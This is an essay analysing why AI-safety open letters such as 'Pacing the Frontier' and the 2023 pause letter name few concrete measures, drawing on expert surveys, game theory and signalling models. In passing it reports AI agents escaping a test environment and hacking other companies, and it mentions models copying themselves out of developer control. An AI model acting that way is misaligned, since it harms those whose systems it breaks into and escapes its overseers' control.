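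- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Luke Bennett of Anthropic thought that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down".
- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, wary of how governments might use such powerful technology, called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement".

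A demand to slow down immediately would have given Hadfield a reason to refuse, and a promise never to ban AI development would have been awkward for Carroll. Peter Wildeford, the head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. The comments also show that the simple formula is too pessimistic, because Krisciunas signed despite having reservations. The space for comments probably made that easier by letting people state their reservations publicly next to their names.

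The request opens with the phrase "building on work already underway" to monitor new models, which seems to have been included for the addressee's sake. Soares thought this made the situation sound more under control than it was. Mowshowitz took it as a way to pitch the idea to the White House by linking it to existing policy. Organisers who address a government have to consider what officials will accept as well as what people will sign.

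### Agreeing on what to do but not why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* describes how people with very different values can agree on what to do and leave the deeper reasons open. Two judges can agree on who should win a case without sharing a theory of justice. People can pass a law to protect an endangered species even if some of them value nature for itself and others think the species might one day yield a medicine.

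Sunstein also discussed the reverse case, where people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Constitutions contain many such principles, such as freedom of speech, which nearly everyone supports even though judges still argue over what it protects. The people who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement likewise share a priority but disagree about which policies would serve it.

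The first kind of agreement may be more useful to an organiser who wants something concrete, which would mean keeping the measure and cutting the reasons. The Statement on Superintelligence partly does this, since a priest and a computer scientist could both support the prohibition without agreeing on what is wrong with building superintelligence. The pause letter instead surrounded one clear request with arguments about elections, safety protocols and new regulators, each of which gave people another chance to object.

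"Strategic ambiguity", a concept the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg introduced in a 1984 article, instead means choosing words that each group can interpret in its own way. Leaders sometimes do this so that people with different goals feel they are working towards the same one. Eisenberg called the result "unified diversity". Ambiguous wording also makes it easier to change course later or to deny having meant something in particular.

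The phrase "address emerging risks" in *Pacing the Frontier* may be an example of deliberate ambiguity. Soares suspected that ordinary readers would think of recent incidents in which AI models broke into other companies' systems, while the signatories might mean AI that escapes human control altogether. He considered the wording evasive. Mowshowitz agreed that it was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but approved of it. Both were inferring the drafters' intentions from the text.

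People who support the same measure for different reasons can say so openly and still know what they have agreed to do, whereas people who endorse an ambiguous phrase may not discover that they disagree until somebody tries to act on it.

### The fear of being held to a claim

Some people refuse to sign a specific claim because they might have to defend it later. The pause letter proposed using the six months to develop protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In an online discussion of the letter, one commenter said they did not believe that any such protocols existed. If the companies did pause, adopted some protocols and declared their systems safe, a signatory who then objected would have to explain why they had signed a letter implying that six months was enough, and the companies could fairly stop trusting what that person said in public.

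Another commenter pointed out that the letter said "at least" six months, so someone who expected the protocols to take much longer could still sign it. The first commenter conceded the point but still refused to sign, mainly because of the sentence calling on governments to step in if the labs did not pause. They said they would have signed a letter that only argued for the pause. This is only one person, but the example fits the arithmetic, because removing one objection was not enough while another remained.

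People may refuse to sign a claim they agree with because they fear being held to it. Someone who is 80% sure that a claim is true still has a one in five chance of looking foolish. Nobody can ever show that "AI should be a global priority" was wrong, as they could with a forecast or a deadline. This fear would also affect an author working alone, who has no coalition to keep together. So if experts are just as vague in articles they write alone, the need to hold a coalition together can't be the only reason for the vagueness.

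### Who can afford to be specific?

The calculation with two groups suggests that organisers can include more detail if they invite only people who already agree. If 98% of a group accepts each clause, even a ten-clause text keeps 82% of the group. A 2023 policy paper on extreme AI risks fits this pattern. Stuart Russell told TIME that he and his co-authors had wanted to present clear thinking "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". Their specific recommendations closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. It helped that they did not need the companies' approval and that they chose measures most experts in their field already supported.

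In a September 2026 statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), a few state lawmakers similarly called on all frontier AI laboratories to "immediately establish" a pacing framework that the labs would negotiate together and third parties could verify. The lawmakers had far fewer people to satisfy than the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier*, and none of them would have to explain the request to an employer.

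*A Right to Warn*, which has thirteen signatories, is another example. Mitchell told Fast Company that she did not find it "particularly wishy-washy". But people who work in the same industry can still disagree, as the comments on *Pacing the Frontier* show.

Sometimes a detail attracts supporters. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) said that he would not have joined a march against AI in general. He went because the marchers had a specific demand, that the head of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. The condition adds detail to the demand, but it also answers the common objection that a lab which stops alone will fall behind. The p^k calculation assumes that each added clause can only lose supporters, so it doesn't account for details like this one, which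 give people who would have refused a vaguer text a reason to sign.

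## Are letters vague because experts do not know what to ask for?

Organisers may not have had any specific measures to leave out, though the coalition explanation assumes they did. If nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, or which policies would help, a letter that only asks people to act may be an honest account of what its signatories know.

Experts could fall short in three ways:

- They may lack a technical method for making very capable AI safe.
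- They may know of several policies but not agree on any of them.
- They may agree on a policy, such as a limit on dangerous abilities, but not on its wording or on the number that goes into it.

Experts who disagree may still each know what to ask for, though. If ten experts each want a different threshold, their joint letter has to leave the threshold out. The coalition explanation already covers that case. Ignorance is a separate explanation only if experts would have no answer when asked individually. Surveys can help test this because respondents answer alone, without having to satisfy other signatories.

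### The missing technical method

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the views of 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk, and describes disagreements in attendees' memos for the summit. Some thought that alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, could be solvable. Others thought that current models were already misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous in more capable models. They also disagreed about whether leaving alignment research to AI was a plan or only a hope.

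*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical safety and security work, and 53 responded. It asked them whether solving each area's main problems would greatly reduce severe harm, and whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. On a five-point scale, preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's control scored 4.0 for importance but only 2.75 for progress. Only four people rated that area, so the exact scores mean little, but the respondents didn't think money would quickly solve every problem they considered important.

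People without a solution can still make a specific request. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a prohibition until scientists agree that development can be safe, which makes sense only if they don't agree yet. A letter could also ask for research money. Of the 53 respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey, 52 rated at least one area highly on both questions, so they could have signed a request for $10 million over two years. They may have been too optimistic, since most of those invited had published in the areas they were rating. Even so, the lack of a technical method doesn't explain why a letter has no amount or date.

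### Agreement on testing and audits

Experts have agreed on some policies for years. A month after the pause letter, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 specialists what the leading AI labs should do, and 51 (55%) answered (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). On average across the 50 practices listed, 85% of respondents were in favor and fewer than 5% were opposed. Nearly all respondents (98%) agreed that labs should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and have outsiders audit it. Respondents from the labs were more supportive overall than those from universities or civil society.

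The survey closed on 8 May 2023, three weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word statement. A lack of recommendations from specialists therefore can't be the reason the statement named no measures.

Later surveys also found strong support for testing and outside scrutiny. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures. Depending on the type of risk, 62–87% thought outside audits before release would be effective. With support from the Future of Life Institute, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national-security specialists between April and July 2026, most of them current or former US officials. Testing and evaluation ranked first among ways to reduce catastrophic risk, although the share who rated it effective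 is 79% in the summary and 74% in the detailed results.

| Survey | Who answered | Strong support | Weaker support or more disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 51 of 92 specialists invited | Outside audits and risk assessment before release: 98% agree | Telling other labs before a release: 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2 |
| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | 76 experts | Reporting safety incidents: 70–91% think it effective | Risk thresholds that trigger a halt: 51–78% |
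| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | 53 of 515 researchers invited | Research on testing for dangerous capabilities | Research on putting safety mechanisms in place |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | 111 national-security specialists | Testing and evaluation: 74–79% think it effective | International coordination: 44% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because supporting a measure is different from thinking it would work. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it, which removes much of what people argue about in practice.

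Schuett and colleagues suspected that fewer people would have agreed if each item had specified exactly how to carry out the practice. "Labs should commission outside audits" does not specify who the auditors are, what access they get or what happens if a model fails. The 98% agreement shows that experts knew which kind of measure they wanted, but not that they could have agreed on a rule.

### Where agreement stops

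Forty-two of the national-security specialists also answered questions about cybersecurity, and 93% of them wanted some regulatory standard for AI. But the group was split on what form it should take: 36% preferred a mix of federal and sector rules, 31% wanted separate standards for each sector, and 26% wanted mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. A letter calling for "a standard" would suit nearly all of them, while one that specified the most popular form would match the first choice of about a third.

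Thresholds divide experts even more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, and 26% set it at 5% or higher, including some who would accept 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to set a limit. So about a quarter of respondents probably did not know what limit to ask for, and no range had a majority because the others disagreed.

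Experts who see different dangers will set different limits. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the typical rating of expected harm was "substantial", but the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Limits also depend on values. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the appetite for risk varies between industries, types of institution and countries, and recommends that companies should not set the limits alone.

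Support for a pause depends on the kind of pause. The specialists in 2023 broadly agreed that a lab should pause development if it detects dangerous capabilities, with an average agreement of 1.6 on a scale from −2 to 2. But Schuett and colleagues thought it was still unclear what exactly a lab should do then, or whether several labs could coordinate a pause. Agreeing on when to resume may be even harder. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts about the risks and the most promising ways to address them, as a step towards agreed conditions for continuing development. It predicts that they would currently give "many contradictory responses and no clear majority".

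Licensing has less support than audits, judging by the nearest items in the 2023 survey. Registering large training runs with a government averaged 1.1 and notifying a government before release averaged 0.9, compared with 1.8 for outside audits. Licensing would also be harder with dozens of developers around the world than with a handful of companies, and foreign-policy experts are split on which to expect. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 of them, 46% predicted that only a few actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54% predicted that dozens of states and other actors would (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*).

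Vague wording can also lower support. Schuett and colleagues deliberately didn't specify which government body should register training runs, and they speculated that this uncertainty was why the item received relatively little support. If they were right, naming a suitable agency would have increased support, contrary to the simple assumption that adding detail only loses signatures.

### Are there good policies that nobody promotes?

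Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, thinks AI governance mainly lacks people to promote policies. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts from 2025, he listed eleven "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but nobody had adequately worked out or taken to decision-makers. They include compulsory insurance for AI developers, an international crisis hotline, and a legal waiver that would let rival labs discuss safety standards without fear of competition law.

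Green-Lowe estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers on AI governance but only 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. He counted staff from organisations' websites and LinkedIn, sorted them by job title and made "a snap judgment" about whether each person worked on AI governance. He didn't publish the list, but he said he would consider sharing it with people who had a good reason to see it and that anyone could rebuild it from public information.

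He left his own ten staff, who were likely to lose their jobs soon, and the 22 people at the research group Epoch AI out of his count. Adding only his staff, as advocates, lowers the ratio to 3.1, while adding only Epoch's, as researchers, raises it to 4.0. So "three or four to one" is a reasonable summary for 2025, although it came from someone whose advocacy group had failed to win funding from most of the field's large donors. The ratio may have fallen since, because 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* reports that several advocacy organisations are expanding or starting up.

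The attendees of the 2026 summit also seemed to want more advocacy. Each could pick up to three of fourteen fields as most needing significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy work ranked near the top, while technical safety research came tenth, with 15% choosing it. But one commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who largely agreed with each other and had recommended memos to them before the poll. Wanting more resources for advocacy also doesn't imply that there are finished policies to advocate.

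Green-Lowe's list suggests that many proposals are unfinished. His group wanted compulsory insurance but never settled how much cover developers should have to buy. Stuart Russell had suggested banning lethal autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams, and Green-Lowe suspected the figure came from an 1868 declaration about exploding musket balls. A 300-gram weapon might be just as deadly, or a heavier one might be just as easy to use against people, so the number needs a better justification. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* also describes many promising ideas as "nowhere near sufficiently developed" for an interested policymaker to implement.

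Some of these gaps are easier to fill than the technical ones. When Green-Lowe's group presented its model legislation, people often asked which government department would run the proposed new office. The group talked to staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, learned that the institute didn't want to enforce safety rules, and concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office. Green-Lowe thought the group found this out because it had to write a bill, and that reading more papers wouldn't have settled the question.

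### What each explanation predicts

If letters were vague mainly because experts don't know what to ask for, experts would also be vague when writing alone or in small groups. The same people would become specific in those settings if the main cause were the need to agree with hundreds of others.

Several small groups have proposed specific measures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) draws on a number of treaty proposals, including *A Narrow Path*, a plan of at least 78 pages by four authors. Such proposals often use the amount of computation used to train a model as a first filter to decide which models to regulate.

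Sam Altman is the best example of one person backing both a general statement and a specific proposal. He and two colleagues proposed an international AI safety agency a week before the 22-word statement appeared with his signature, so he can't have learned about the idea afterwards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also did both, but he had months to work out the details between signing *Pacing the Frontier* in the summer of 2026 and publishing a legislative plan that November.

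Other cases are better explained by experts not knowing what to ask for. The Beijing scientists were a small group of experts meeting in person, yet they left out the computing thresholds above which developers should register their models. The red lines team was unsure how to word its prohibitions. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, commenting under his own name on *Pacing the Frontier*, didn't know what form the pacing tools should take. AI companies don't have to hold a coalition together when they write their safety frameworks, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds their thresholds ad hoc, poorly justified and often impossible to compare. Companies also have another reason to be vague, since a threshold that outsiders can't audit constrains them less.

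These cases are also a biased sample, because a signatory with no idea what to ask for will probably never write about it. Altman's proposal shows that at least one signatory had something specific in mind, but it doesn't show that most of the other 350 did.

On balance, ignorance is a poor explanation for letters that name no measures. Experts had measures to suggest in 2023, and they still support many of the same ones. But the coalition explanation doesn't easily account for leaving out the most popular measures either. If 98% of specialists accept outside audits, a letter asking for them should lose only about 2% of the signatures from that group. Executives may have been less willing to accept audits than the lab staff who answered the survey, or the organisers may have wanted a short message, which was the other reason Dan Hendrycks gave.

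The two explanations are much harder to separate when a letter leaves out a threshold. Some experts have no number in mind and the others disagree on the number, so both explanations predict a letter without one. An organiser could learn more by asking each signatory privately what threshold they would set. If most gave no answer, ignorance would be the better explanation. If they gave very different numbers, it would be more likely that the letter left the threshold out to keep the coalition together.

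## What does a letter do if it proposes little?

People sign open letters that name no specific measures, so they presumably expect these letters to do some good. Such a letter might show worried people that others share their worry, protect officials and companies that want to act, or bring a problem to governments' attention. It might also be evidence of what well-informed people believe. Whether letters have achieved any of this is a separate question.

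### What did signatories of the pause letter expect?

Within two months of the pause letter, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked some of its first signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, they sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory at MIT. They received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%. They spoke to 21 signatories, and others filled in an online form.

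Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

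But they all thought that companies were developing AI too fast, and they hoped to reach three audiences:

- **Developers.** Some signatories sympathised with the companies, which were caught in a race that none could safely leave alone, and wanted to give them a way out.
- **Regulators.** Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would.
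- **The public.** Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models more predictable, would have been happy with a letter that drew attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

The pause letter was unusually specific, yet most of these people used it as a general warning. Counting their signatures as votes for a pause would have been a mistake. Vardi's signature also shows that some people will sign a letter even when they have many objections to it, which the simple p^k calculation doesn't allow for.

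The study has a strong selection bias, which Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged. They surveyed only people who had signed, so they missed those who shared the worry but refused to sign because of the proposed remedy. Their results are therefore poor evidence of how many signatures a letter loses by including a disputed clause. Most of the people they emailed did not reply, and MIT was overrepresented. The letter was already famous by the time of the interviews, so signatories could easily have come to believe that they had wanted publicity all along.

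### Why do worried people stay silent?

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described how people hide their opinions when they expect disapproval or punishment. If many people do this, everyone underestimates how common the opinion is, which gives those who hold it another reason to hide it. Kuran used this to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe seemed stable until 1989 and then collapsed within months. Once some people protested openly, others discovered how many of their neighbours agreed with them.

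The Center for AI Safety described a milder version of the problem in the preface to its 2023 statement, writing that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of advanced AI. A few months earlier, the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea that AI could cause human extinction. The organisers wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took the risks seriously.

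Common knowledge requires people to know not only a fact but also that others know it. The political scientist Michael Chwe gave an example in *Rational Ritual* (2001). Two colleagues stand at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement calls out to invite them both for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. Both may hear the friend and still stay on the bus, because neither is sure that the other heard. If they make eye contact, they can both get off. Chwe argued that public ceremonies and widely watched advertisements help people coordinate in a similar way, because everyone in the audience knows that others are watching too.

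When a newspaper prints the names of a letter's signatories, researchers learn that their colleagues are worried and know that others have learned it too. If an organiser instead emailed a hundred researchers separately to tell them that most of their colleagues were worried, they would all learn the same fact, but none would know who else had received the email.

Several employees gave this as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. John Schulman wrote that the statement helps "establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various labs see that all the others also want to slow down. David Clyde of OpenAI, who feared every future without a negotiated slowdown, considered "demonstrating broad agreement" a valuable step in itself.

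### How can one person stop a crowd of a hundred?

In his 1978 article *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on one person. He imagined a hundred people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each.

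The person with threshold 0 starts alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, then the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

Suppose the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still starts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

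In general, let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. When n people have joined, F(n) people are willing to take part, and the process stops once F(n) = n. In the first crowd, F(n) = n + 1 until everyone has joined, so one more person is ready to join at each step. In the second, F(1) = 1, so the process stops after one person has joined.

The same could happen among 100 researchers who would each call AI dangerous in public once enough colleagues had done so. If only one of them speaks out, the other 99 could still be almost as willing to do so as the members of a group in which everyone does.

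An organiser can get around the gap by asking people privately and promising to publish their names together. In the second crowd, three names are enough: the person with threshold 0 and the two people with threshold 2. Each of those two will appear beside the two others they need. Once these names are public, the person with threshold 3 joins, then the person with threshold 4, and so on until all 100 have signed. If the organiser instead collects every name before publishing, each person appears beside 99 others, which is enough for even the most cautious.

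The Future of Life Institute approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before it published the pause letter, according to Struckman and Kupiec. There are also signs of private recruiting for *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signers on the day of release, 86% of the 1,324 names that Willison listed five days later, though some of them may have signed after the letter appeared that day.

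In Granovetter's basic example, people decide whether to join based only on how many others have joined, but real signatories also care who has signed. An engineer might decline to sign after fifty strangers have, yet sign as soon as their manager does. Organisers who recruit a few famous people first may therefore need fewer signatures to persuade everyone they ask afterwards.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

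In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided" in response to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its restrictions on military use. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to get Google and OpenAI to accept what Anthropic had rejected. They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together", as Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported.

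The signatories described the problem almost exactly as Chwe might have. They wrote that the Pentagon was dividing the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and they added that "that strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the next sentence, in which they gave the letter's purpose as "shared understanding and solidarity".

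Suppose each company would refuse the Pentagon's terms if the other did, but would accept them rather than lose the work to its rival. A negotiator could then win over both by hinting to each that the other was about to agree. The hint would be less believable if hundreds of the rival's employees had publicly objected.

The organisers said they were unaffiliated with any AI company or political group. They verified signatures but let signatories hide their names. By Thursday evening, 26 February, more than 160 people at Google and 40 at OpenAI had signed. Google's parent company had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI an estimated 10,000 at most, so the signatories made up about 0.1% and 0.4% of the two workforces. The total later approached 1,000, according to TechRadar.

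That growth seems to fit Granovetter's model better than the growth of *Pacing the Frontier* does, since most people signed after the first names were public. But the Pentagon had meanwhile designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which alarmed many engineers, so the later signers may have been reacting to that news rather than to earlier signatures.

The letter was also limited because employees don't decide which contracts their company accepts. However many signed, each company still had to guess what the other's executives would do. Sam Altman partly answered that question the next day by saying that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, as reported in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). The timing alone doesn't show that the letter prompted him.

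### Is it enough for rivals to know that they are all worried?

Axios called the AI labs' position in July 2026 a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because they might all be safer if everyone slowed down, but any lab that slowed alone would fall behind. That description also fits an assurance game, in which common knowledge is much more useful. The table gives one lab's payoffs in each game, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

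| This lab | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Slows down | Races | 1 | 1 |

The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in whether a lab would rather race when its rival has slowed down. In the assurance game it wouldn't, so two frightened labs could slow down together once each was confident that the other would. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Learning that the rival is frightened too doesn't change that, so to slow down together the labs would need some way to check on each other and punish cheating.

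People who signed the pause letter disagreed about which of these games the companies were playing. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies were not trying to destroy the world but did not trust each other to pause, which fits the assurance game. Perilli thought that nobody with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence would let a group of researchers get in the way, which is closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

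*Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools to pace AI development, so it does not rely on common knowledge alone. Experts told Nolan that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, the missing details about verification and shared rules matter far more than the number of signatures.

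### Cover for people who already want to act

A letter can also make it safer for people to act on what they already believe. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that it "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". A manager who delays a product can point to the signatories when investors complain.

Suppose an official is considering a safety rule that would do 10 units of good, but there is an even chance that people will later dismiss the danger as hype, and the official would then lose 30 units of reputation. The expected loss is 15 units, which is more than the good the rule would do, so it is safer to do nothing. If hundreds of leading scientists have signed a warning, the official can say that the best experts agreed, and might lose only 12 units. The expected loss falls to 6 and the official acts,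 although neither the danger nor the official's opinion of it has changed.

The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described a similar effect among investment managers in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). A mistake hurts a manager's reputation less when everyone else makes it too, so managers have a reason to follow each other even when their own information favors a different choice. The cover they get from acting together can therefore protect bad decisions as well as good ones.

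A letter may also make inaction riskier for officials, because one who ignored a famous warning can't easily claim later that nobody saw the danger coming.

The day after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, according to Axios. This was presumably easier for a chief executive to say when more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies had just signed a similar statement. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the companies wanted the option to slow down at some point, with support from a third party.

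A vague letter gives officials a little political cover for many policies. An official could cite the 2023 statement on extinction in support of almost any safety policy, including licences for the most advanced models, but an opponent could fairly reply that the signatories never asked for licences. A letter that proposed licences would give much stronger cover for that policy, but it would be little help to an official who preferred a treaty.

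It is hard to tell whether cover changes what anyone does, because the people who use it have no reason to say so. Reiner thought the companies had slowed down after the pause letter, but he admitted it was impossible to know whether they would otherwise have moved even faster.

### Can a problem reach politicians before its solution?

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how issues come to the attention of the US government. By "agenda" he meant the list of subjects that officials are seriously considering at a given time, not a plan for research or policy. He based his account on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy.

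Kingdon described three streams that develop largely independently. In one, people come to see a condition as a problem. In another, specialists work out proposals, often years before any politician is interested. The third is politics, including elections, public mood and changes of government. Major policy change becomes likely when the streams meet during a "policy window", which may soon close.

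On this account, it makes sense for a letter to describe only a problem. The people best at attracting attention may not be the best at writing regulations, and specialists may already have proposals waiting. An organiser who insisted on settling the solution first might miss the opportunity.

Accidents and crises can also create an opportunity for regulation. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that many people think a technology can be regulated only after a first catastrophe. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Officials who were asking what had gone wrong could read a request from the industry's own staff. The timing also makes it difficult to separate the attention the letter attracted from the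 attention the break-ins would have attracted anyway.

But Kingdon distinguished between the subjects officials pay attention to and the shorter list of subjects on which they are about to decide. He thought a problem was much more likely to reach the second list if somebody had attached a workable proposal to it. A letter that names only a problem can therefore help draw officials' attention, but somebody else has to have a proposal ready before they lose interest. Jason Green-Lowe's list of orphaned policies suggests that in AI governance there is often no proposal ready.

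### How much does a signature reveal?

For someone outside the AI companies, a letter can be evidence about what the people inside believe. The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) why some signals are more believable than others. Employers can learn about ability from a degree only if less able people find it harder to get one.

A signature is likewise stronger evidence of worry if people who aren't worried seldom sign. Suppose half of a company's employees are worried, and 10% of the worried employees sign a letter but only 1% of the others do. The chance that a given signatory is worried is then 10/11, or 91%. If signing is easy and pleases the boss, perhaps 5% of the unworried employees sign too, and the chance falls to 67%.

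The shares of staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first evening come from a count by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| Total | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

Trask counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, which might count someone twice if they also left a comment. His totals are only 2–6% higher than those in a copy of the list from the same day, so double counting can't have mattered much. The employee counts are rougher, because people write their own LinkedIn profiles and may not update them when they change jobs.

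Google's share is the least reliable. The 10,219 employees are presumably those of DeepMind alone, but the launch-day list of *Pacing the Frontier* signatories also includes people from other parts of the company under "Google", such as a security officer at Google Cloud. DeepMind's true share is therefore probably below 1.9%. The 199 signatures equal about 0.1% of all employees at Google's parent company.

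These shares are not estimates of how many employees are worried. If only worried employees sign, a 4% share means that about 40% are worried if one in ten of them signs, and 8% if half of them do.

Anthropic's higher share might show that its staff are more worried, but signing was probably also easier for them because their chief executive and several co-founders had signed. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the letter as companies, but Mowshowitz quoted no endorsement from Google, so a Google employee's signature may have taken more courage and may be stronger evidence of worry.

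The share of signatories who stay anonymous gives a rough idea of how risky people thought it was to sign. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) hid their names. Two years earlier, six of the thirteen signatories of *A Right to Warn* (46%) hid theirs. That letter criticised the companies instead of asking the government for help, so one would expect a larger share to stay anonymous, though thirteen people are too few for a precise comparison.

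The mix of signatories matters as well. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan it was striking that so many people from bitterly competing companies agreed. If only Anthropic's staff had signed, readers could have suspected them of wanting to hold back OpenAI. Signatures from several rivals are harder to explain that way, although the rivals might all benefit from rules that keep out newcomers.

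Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now forecasts how AI might develop, published revised probabilities that were noticeably more optimistic about how the world would handle advanced AI. He attributed the change largely to the letter, along with other evidence from the previous two months. Mowshowitz thought such updates reflected both the letter's expected effects and the discovery that so many people were willing to sign it. The part of the update that comes from this discovery doesn't depend on whether the US government does what the signatories asked.

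Chief executives' signatures are the hardest to interpret. A slowdown could cost them a lot, which would make their support strong evidence, but critics argue that warning about how powerful AI will become is also good publicity for the companies that sell it.

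## Is it a mistake to sign a statement that names no policy?

A vague letter can be useful and still be a bad thing to sign. Critics object that signatories lend their names to proposals they haven't seen, that nobody can judge a goal without knowing how governments would enforce it, and that signatories don't agree on what they have asked for. Others say mild wording hides the danger, or that the letters are mostly publicity for AI companies. None of these objections shows that signing is always a mistake, but some are good reasons to read a vague text closely for the policy it might imply.

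### Approving of proposals that don't exist yet

The economics blogger Noah Smith refused when a friend asked him to sign "We Must Act Now", because he couldn't find any policy in it. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026), he worried that the organisers might later publish a second statement with specific proposals. Few people, he thought, would check who had signed only the first, so readers would associate him with ideas he had never seen. He said he would consider signing if the organisers spelled out what they wanted.

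The economist Brad DeLong republished the essay and called the trick Smith feared the "politician's syllogism", a term from the British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*. It goes, "We must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this." The first "something" means at least one action, but the conclusion treats it as the particular action the speaker has in mind. Suppose three economists each favor a different policy and oppose the other two. All three can sign "we must act", but an organiser who then claims that the signatories wanted one of those policies is wrong about two of them.

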